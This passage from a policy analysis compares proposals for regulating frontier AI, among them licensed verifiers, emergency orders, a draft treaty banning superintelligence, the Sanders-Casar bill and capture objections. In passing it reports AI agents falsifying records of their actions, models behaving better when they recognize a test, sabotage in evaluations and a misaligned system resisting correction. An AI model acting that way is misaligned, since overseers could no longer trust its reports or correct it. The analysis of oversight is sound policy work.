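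Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law. But it wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Under the bill, a developer has 14 days to tell its verifier what it has done or intends to do about a recommended fix, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the fix.

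If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of the model:

- A **provisional order** needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It can also ask for a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order.
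- A **final order** needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it after making a new finding, and the developer can challenge it in court.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. Those penalties are large enough to matter even to a company with $20 billion in revenue. However, a developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore stop work on a model for about six weeks, and the developer might lose much of its lead over its rivals.

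No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some of the summer's improvisation, but it would also leave the decision to one cabinet member, who might share the president's wish for faster development.

The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Unlike SB 53, it lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident even if no one is injured, although it does not define the term.

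Its thresholds are weaker in two ways. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as large, so one that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing would avoid the framework and the audits, and face only the emergency orders and the lightest duties. The under secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if Anthropic is right that dangerous models will need less computing power over time, some of them will fall outside the law.

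More surprisingly, the bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion. Many people would not accept that risk, particularly if the benefits went mostly to the company and its customers.

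The bill could lose support from people who otherwise like it because it would preempt state laws. It would replace the disclosure, audit and reporting duties in laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue for some penalties. The organizations that signed ARI's letter want Congress to let states go further than the federal law, and Amodei now wants this too.

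### The Senate talks and the new Congress

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in 2026. "Guardrails there make sense to me," Thune said of frontier models (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*).

The main idea was a "duty of care". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also discussing a power to block models, which companies could challenge in federal court, and a bar on some state laws. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable". Such a flexible standard can keep up with the technology,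 but companies may not know whether they have met it until an official or a judge tells them.

The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there was no bipartisan agreement on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. There was still no agreed text in early December.

Democrats then won both chambers, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill or whether to override state laws.

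Trump is another obstacle because he has suggested that existing powers are enough. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With everyone voting and every Democrat in favor, supporters would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is a lot, though the issue does not split neatly along party lines. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz said he hoped both parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

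A Democratic bill might be stricter than either of these. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed in October that audits confirm a developer meets federal standards before it releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

### Comparisons with aircraft, banks and drugs

Supporters often point out that governments already require testing in other dangerous industries. The comparisons are useful, but each of those regulators relies on evidence that is harder to get for AI.

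The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For large aircraft, a system failure that would destroy the plane should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can run a test that long, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a combination of failures would destroy the plane. They can do this because they understand how the parts work and depend on each other. Nobody can yet break a frontier model into parts with known failure rates. An uncertified aircraft is also fairly harmless while it stays on the ground, but an unreleased model can attack another company over the internet.

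Bank supervision is the best model for embedded evaluators because supervisors keep watching after a bank opens, and the danger changes between formal inspections. Supervisors can measure a bank's capital, its bad loans and the cash it could raise in a panic, but alignment has no equivalent of a capital ratio. Access is also not enough unless supervisors act on what they find. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time.

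**Drugs.** This comparison is closer in one respect, because regulators approve some drugs without fully understanding how they work. They rely on trials that compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. But a model, unlike a drug, may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A frontier model would also be obsolete long before it got through a process as slow as drug approval, which typically takes seven to eight years, according to Amodei.

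Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI more generally with mature industries such as nuclear power, where operators regularly assess risks extensively. He thinks reaching that level of understanding for AI could easily take decades. Rules written too early could be misguided, but waiting for maturity could mean tolerating a lot of risk. He therefore suggests that companies adopt imperfect safety practices early and keep revising them, and that policymakers encourage this.

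The FRONTIER Act partly follows that advice by letting verifiers update their methods and requiring officials to review the minimum standards every year. Regular updating is a better lesson to take from other industries than any particular test, but it means the first licensed verifiers would use much weaker methods than aircraft inspectors do.

### What a test can show

If the methods are that weak, a model could pass every test and still be dangerous. Suppose evaluators give a model 10,000 independent chances to sabotage its work, and it never does. Under a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people give the model 100 million similar tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 30,000 acts of sabotage daily. Even this limit holds only if the test resembles real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

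Advocates reply that a law doesn't have to require proof of safety. Amodei accepts that developers can never reduce the risk to "precisely zero", but thinks they can make it very small. The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether the benefits outweigh the risk. A test can also reveal a danger even though it can't rule one out. If a model gives evaluators working instructions for a biological weapon, they have learned enough to justify stopping its release.

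This is a good answer to people who think testing is pointless, but a less convincing reason to feel safe about a model that passes. Companies and customers might relax after a clean result, and a faster release based on false confidence could be worse than no test. Mowshowitz notes that the major developers already test their models before release, so a law would add the most by requiring better testing from companies that would otherwise do it badly and by forcing all companies to respond to the results.

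Test results may be unclear most of the time, and the two proposals handle that uncertainty differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary has to justify an emergency order, so a model whose safety is uncertain would normally be allowed. Under Amodei's fifth principle, a model that had passed a capability threshold could be blocked unless safety had improved to match, so uncertainty would count against the developer. The second approach would prevent more disasters but also block more harmless models. The choice between them matters more when tests are weak, because more results will be unclear.

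## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Some people want governments to prohibit superintelligence, at least until researchers know how to make it safe. They argue that nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people, and that nobody could correct a misaligned one because it could stop anyone who tried. They think no result on today's tests could justify building such a system, and that pacing development only delays the danger.

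### Why supporters of a ban don't trust pacing

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on the weaker claim that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against much smaller risks.

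Supporters of a prohibition cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These researchers are a minority, and their answers are opinions about something nobody has observed. But building superintelligence in the hope that they are wrong would be a very large risk.

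Scher and colleagues point out that developers still can't reliably stop existing models from lying to users or being jailbroken. They expect much harder alignment problems to appear only when a model is capable enough that people could not recover from a failure. If so, fixing the faults of weaker models may be poor preparation for those problems.

Suppose developers build 30 more generations of models, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent, whether a new generation arrives every six months or every two years. Pacing lowers the total risk only if the extra time makes each generation safer. If it cuts the risk per generation to 0.5 percent, the total falls to about 14 percent. Amodei expects a large improvement in safety from pacing. Supporters of a ban doubt it, and would consider even 14 percent far too high.

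Nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, which is a good reason not to build it now. The argument for a halt that may last decades is weaker, because present ignorance is little evidence of how long the ignorance will last.

Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the best-known public call for a ban, the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. According to a later version of Scher and colleagues' paper, the statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, even a safe system would stay banned if the public didn't want it.

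### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement to put such a ban into practice. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

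The treaty limits the number of computing operations used to train a new model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The treaty's limits are very low. California's disclosure law starts at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty bans training altogether. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have prohibited its training. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Under the treaty, people could keep using the models they already have.

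Governments would trace existing AI chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections, and would track new ones as manufacturers produce them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to these facilities, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips.

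If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². So a small group could secretly complete a training run that requires approval, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

Research into better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing power ineffective. The paper cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought roughly two years' worth of improvement.

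The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI models more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Work on narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could watch for it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that the training runs they approve use no new methods.

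Supporters of the treaty concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research restrictions are probably also the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Data centers use a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to detect than an idea for a better algorithm, which can fit in a notebook. Testing that idea at scale still takes chips, however.

Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and the equipment for making them. Anyone working toward superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then other measures to disrupt the project. Such measures against nuclear programs have included sabotage and air strikes. These threats are much more believable against a small country than against the United States or China, so the treaty would depend mostly on those two countries continuing to want it.

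The paper leaves open the exact conditions for ending the halt. They might include years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders could also require solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

The plan depends on stopping AI development before AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones, which would be more intrusive. AI has taken on more AI research since Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty, so it would probably be harder to enforce now.

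### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

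Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before deploying it. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". This would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

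Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which could arguably have covered chatbots already on sale. The version they introduced within three weeks covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is narrower, but a company would still need to know which domains count and whether to compare its model with an average person or the best expert.

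The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions, so the bill might ban models that already exist if it is read strictly.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The House and Senate bills are still in committee and will expire with this Congress in early January. Democratic majorities may make a new version easier to pass, but Trump would probably veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill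 to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate supports their objection. The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban, but the American pause would take effect even if no ban had been agreed.

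### The lawsuit to freeze development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to impose a freeze on AI capabilities without waiting for Congress. The four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of SpaceX, which now includes xAI. They want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the complaint. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research to build more capable ones.

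The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or safety. Their evidence includes the summer's security incidents and the executives' warnings about catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the complaint's claim that "there is no reliable method" for controlling the systems.

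The lawsuit is at an early stage. The groups may have trouble persuading a judge to stop five companies' research over disasters that haven't happened. An order would also require the court to decide when one model is more capable than another, and it would leave every other developer free to continue.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less than a freeze. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge might accept these conditions more readily than a freeze because OpenAI could keep developing models if it met them.

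Even groups that fear superintelligence disagree about how far to go. The Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban in September, preferring "a more measured approach", but joined the lawsuit seven weeks later.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. On October 8, 2026, he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei takes nearly the opposite view of what insiders can achieve. He believes a careful company can lead its competitors to adopt better practices, which requires employees who care about safety.

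The Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. OpenAI staff noticed warning signs weeks beforehand, which outsiders could not have done, but that was not enough to stop the attack.

One resignation probably changes little, since the company can hire a replacement, perhaps a less careful one. Hundreds of resignations could slow a company down, because few people have the necessary skills. But if all the resignations came from one company, its rivals would gain. Like their employers, employees might succeed by acting together, but those who act alone may only weaken the more careful side.

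Employees who stay at AI developers can also speak out. Those who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill publicly supported a ban on what their employers are trying to build. They may be more persuasive as insiders, at least while their employers tolerate their speaking out.

### Objections to a ban

A ban would delay whatever good superintelligence could do. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs, and both the treaty and the bill allow safer AI, but a more capable system might cure diseases that narrow tools can't.

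How long a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk it removes, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, and that a delay would remove a 10 percent risk of killing all 8 billion people alive. The delay would then prevent 800 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 13 years. A delay longer than that would cause more deaths than it prevented. If the risk were 1 percent, the limit would be about 16 months. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist after an extinction. Counting them would justify a much longer delay, as would assuming that superintelligence would prevent fewer deaths.

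Another objection is that a government can't ban something it can't define. The treaty mostly avoids this problem by limiting training and research instead of identifying superintelligence, but it would also prohibit many harmless models. OpenAI's proposal for limits that rise as safety improves would prohibit fewer of them, but somebody would have to decide when each increase was safe.

The risk of secret projects is a harder objection to answer. A ban makes cheating more tempting, because a government that cheats successfully while everyone else has stopped could gain an enormous lead. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide when governments are tracking them. They admit that tracking may fail, and leaders could someday have to choose between letting a secret project finish and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence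 themselves.

A government that tracks chips and questions researchers could also abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the current path is worse. They argue that if a company managed to align a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built. To limit the danger from the treaty, Scher and colleagues would keep its powers narrow and share control among countries. Those safeguards seem less dependable in a country whose courts and press can't challenge the government.

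Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He expects a pause to be one of the hardest agreements to reach with authoritarian governments. He also wants developers to keep learning from more capable models, which could do more of the safety research.

Scher and colleagues agree that governments don't yet have the political will for a halt, but think leaders would find it if they understood the danger. That may be too hopeful, since leaders could understand the danger and still distrust each other. To the objection that a halt is undesirable, they reply that AI systems good enough to solve alignment may be misaligned, while weaker ones may not be able to solve it. This is a strong reason not to depend on automated research but a weaker reason to rule it out, because AI could speed up many smaller pieces of safety work even if nobody trusted it with the whole problem.

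The two sides could still begin with the same steps. Scher and colleagues would build up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures between countries, and Amodei also wants to start with the easier agreements. If a much more capable model later passed every agreed safety test, Amodei would let its developer continue, but Scher and colleagues would keep the ban until alignment research had been successful for years.

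## The objections that guardrails protect large companies or aim at the wrong target

Supporters of a ban think ordinary guardrails do too little. Other critics worry about who would write the guardrails, or doubt that AI developers are the right place to put them. They make three separate objections, which people often run together:

- **Capture.** Large companies will help write rules that only large companies can afford, and the rules will keep competitors out.
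- **Conflict of interest.** Companies that profit from the race should not decide how fast it goes.
- **Misplaced focus.** Restraining a few developers will do less for safety than preparing everyone else for AI.

The objections call for different remedies. Someone who fears regulatory capture may want lighter rules or exemptions for small companies, but someone who distrusts the companies' motives should want stronger public rules, because without them those companies set the pace of AI development.

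### The cartel argument

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied to Amodei's September essay the next day. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he writes that "AI needs guardrails," but he objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing the world's safety standards while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He calls them a cartel, though whether their cooperation would break competition law is a separate question.

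His main precedent is bond rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three rating agencies official status. It never published criteria for how another firm could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies also collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. They later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

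The rating agencies are a fairly good precedent for the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, since developers would choose and pay the verifiers. That is a good reason to publish the licensing criteria and keep admitting new verifiers. But a government agency gave the rating agencies their privileged position, which is awkward for Gomez because he expects solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also praised Trump for opposing self-regulation, two weeks before Trump signed an accord based on it.

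Gomez has a commercial interest too. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own computers, so it gains when they distrust the big American developers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone until the end of the month. Cohere then had a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Having a commercial interest doesn't make Gomez or Anthropic's Amodei wrong.

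The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* is more hostile to regulation, arguing that Amodei's proposals would "strangle new companies in the cradle" whatever his intentions. It also suggests a financial motive, since frontier developers spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and if they all slowed down, each could spend less without fear of falling behind. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, adds in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so the developers could earn more by selling what they already have.

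The article compares AI companies to railroads. Railroad cartels lobbied for laws that made them publish their rates, because secret discounts had let members undercut each other. Embedded evaluators could similarly help AI companies enforce an agreement by showing whether each company was keeping to it. But the evaluators would look at safety practices, not prices, and they could report to the government instead of to competitors.

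The financial motive is plausible for OpenAI, whose losses were still growing in mid-2026. It is weaker for Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic had made a profit two quarters in a row. Amodei also asked the Senate for testing and audits in 2023. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that Amodei was calling for regulation long before he had the power to impose any. So he probably didn't invent the danger to protect Anthropic's lead, although he may still prefer regulation that suits Anthropic.

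### What compliance costs

The capture argument depends on compliance being expensive enough to keep competitors out. A federal rule proposed under President Joe Biden would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this is about 333 hours each.

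Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that the estimate was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a payments company, guessed that each developer would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots, which estimated 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year, but he calls such estimates "heroic". SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a full safety framework as well as reports, so they may cost more than the federal rule would have, although the largest developers already write frameworks.

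Estimates of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act vary widely. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000, or up to 17 percent of development costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) puts the cost of a strict draft of the rules at between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a large general-purpose model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had some reason to prefer low numbers. But much of the gap probably comes from the size of the projects, since €400,000 is 17 percent of the cost of a project of about €2.4 million but only 0.04 percent of the cost of a €1 billion model.

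Suppose a rule costs every developer $815,500 a year, the top of Wan's range:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.004 percent |
| Small | $240 million | 0.34 percent |

Relative to revenue, the smaller company's burden is more than 80 times as heavy. The $240 million is the annual recurring revenue Cohere had reportedly reached, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*. For a start-up with $5 million in revenue, the same cost would be 16 percent of revenue. a16z (2026), an investment firm that backs start-ups, makes this general point about antitrust rules and adds that vague rules are especially hard on small companies, which may give up a lawful activity because they can't risk an investigation.

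The usual reply is to exempt small companies, and the state laws mostly do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law is designed to apply to small developers, and that the RAISE Act also exempts academic research at universities. A company with $240 million in revenue would fall below the $500 million line for the heaviest duties. Cohere has also concentrated on smaller models, so it may not use enough computing power for the laws to cover it at all. A company that had just crossed the revenue line would spend about 0.16 percent of its revenue complying with the rule in the example.

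That cost is also small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, which Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts at several billion dollars. The paper counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. Paperwork costing less than $1 million a year is unlikely to be what prevents a sixth company from building a frontier model.

The EU's data protection law is a less reassuring precedent. After it took effect in 2018, websites dropped small technology suppliers more often than large ones, at least at first, and the market became more concentrated. Something similar could happen in AI if customers decided that large developers were legally safer. But the data protection law applies to companies of nearly every size, while the state AI laws put most of their duties on a handful of very large ones.

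European rules for the most capable models give small developers less relief, because they depend on computing power rather than revenue. The European Commission has proposed extending some of the AI Act's simpler procedures from small companies to somewhat larger ones. Lawmakers could also change thresholds to cover more companies. California's yearly review covers both the revenue and computing thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, so a developer that is exempt today may not remain so.

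Delay could harm a start-up more than paperwork would. A start-up with $120 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month would lose a sixth of its remaining time if it had to wait two months for approval to sell its first model. A large company could keep selling its older models while it waited. A law that requires approval is therefore more likely to protect large companies than one that requires disclosure, and it has a greater need for an exemption or a strict deadline for the regulator.

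### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can then download, inspect, change and run the model. This lets small companies build on a capable model without paying to train one, and no company or government can remotely switch off their copies.

A developer that releases a model's weights also can't take the model back. The law Anthropic proposed in June would let the government reverse a release, which works for a model that people use through its developer's servers but not for one they have already downloaded. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California's SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement in the vetoed SB 1047. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would in effect ban open-weight models.

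Mandatory tests could also be harder to pass for developers that publish their models' weights. Suppose two models can both help someone make a biological weapon. One developer keeps its model on its own servers, blocks dangerous requests and watches for suspicious users. The other publishes its weights, so users can remove the safeguards with a little extra training. A sensible evaluator would have to judge the open model by what it can do without safeguards. The open model might therefore fail a test that the closed one passes, although their capabilities are the same.

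This would help companies that sell closed models, but it isn't necessarily regulatory capture, because open models are harder to control. The fairest approach may be to judge a new open model by how much danger it adds to what people can already download. That would allow most open releases and stop the few that give users a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

Restricting open models would also harm safety in some ways. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face couldn't use Anthropic's models to analyze the July attack because their safeguards restricted cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, a Chinese open model. This is a strong example of why defenders need capable models, though developers could solve part of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on trusted defenders.

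According to the article, open models may be the real target of the regulations Amodei wants. Evidence about the wider industry is mixed. In July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter supporting open-weight models, and it soon had more than 50 signatories. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed it but Anthropic didn't. Altman also wants safety standards to ensure that new companies and open-model companies can compete, according to C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares*. Signing a letter takes little effort, but members of a cartel against open models would be unlikely to take these positions.

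Existing laws can create problems for small developers who use open models. The EU exempts certain open-source models from some documentation duties, but not the most capable ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count the computing power used to modify a model as well as the power used to train it originally. On one reading, a start-up that slightly modifies someone else's very large open model could itself become a frontier developer. Its low revenue would still exempt it from most of the duties, but legislators could remove the doubt by counting only the computing power that the start-up adds.

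### What would show capture

How companies respond to a proposed safety law is better evidence of whether it serves them than the fact that one of them could gain from it. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for the AI industry, campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the group's biggest donor, so he presumably didn't expect the act to protect OpenAI from competition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53.

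However, large companies can also capture a law by weakening it, or by replacing strict state rules with mild federal ones. OpenAI now supports national rules, so the details of what it asks for matter more than its general support. Several developments would make the cartel argument more convincing:

- Officials extend the rules to smaller companies without evidence that their models are dangerous.
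- Regulators license only a few evaluators and don't publish the criteria for joining them.
- Developers keep their revenue just below a threshold, or stop releasing open models, and say the law is the reason.
- During a joint slowdown, companies cut their spending on training but don't spend more on safety.

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and most of its duties apply to only a few companies, so it is too early to judge its effect on competition.

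### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and thinks he is sincere. But he objects that Anthropic is winning the race and that every part of Amodei's plan benefits it. For example, Amodei wants the government to require the kinds of tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals when they get in its way.

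Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. He thinks a voluntary version would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Pay is part of the problem. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earns a fifth of that may eventually apply for one. The evaluators' own rules might not prevent this, since *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that their conflict-of-interest standard overlooks pending job offers.

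Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei called regulating all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, and by November he wanted regulators to be able to stop a training run. Some of his proposals, such as the waiting period for new models, would also cost Anthropic a good deal.

Even if Amodei's advice is good, a public body should check it. Lucia Velasco, an economist who formerly led AI policy at a United Nations office, makes a similar point about OpenAI in Goldman's article. She calls the company "the most interested party" in the debate over its policy ideas, but doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss them.

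The remedy is more public control over the rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer to develop common standards, but also involving governments and civil society and making the results enforceable. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Both suggestions need officials who understand the technology well enough to disagree with the companies, and such people are expensive for the same reason that independent evaluators are.

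### Preparing society instead of restraining developers

Rules might aim at the wrong target even if no company has shaped them to its own advantage. A modest version of this criticism is that the laws may cover the wrong models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warns that thresholds based on computing power may cover harmless models and miss smaller ones that cause real harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*.

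In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI might discover new drugs much faster, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

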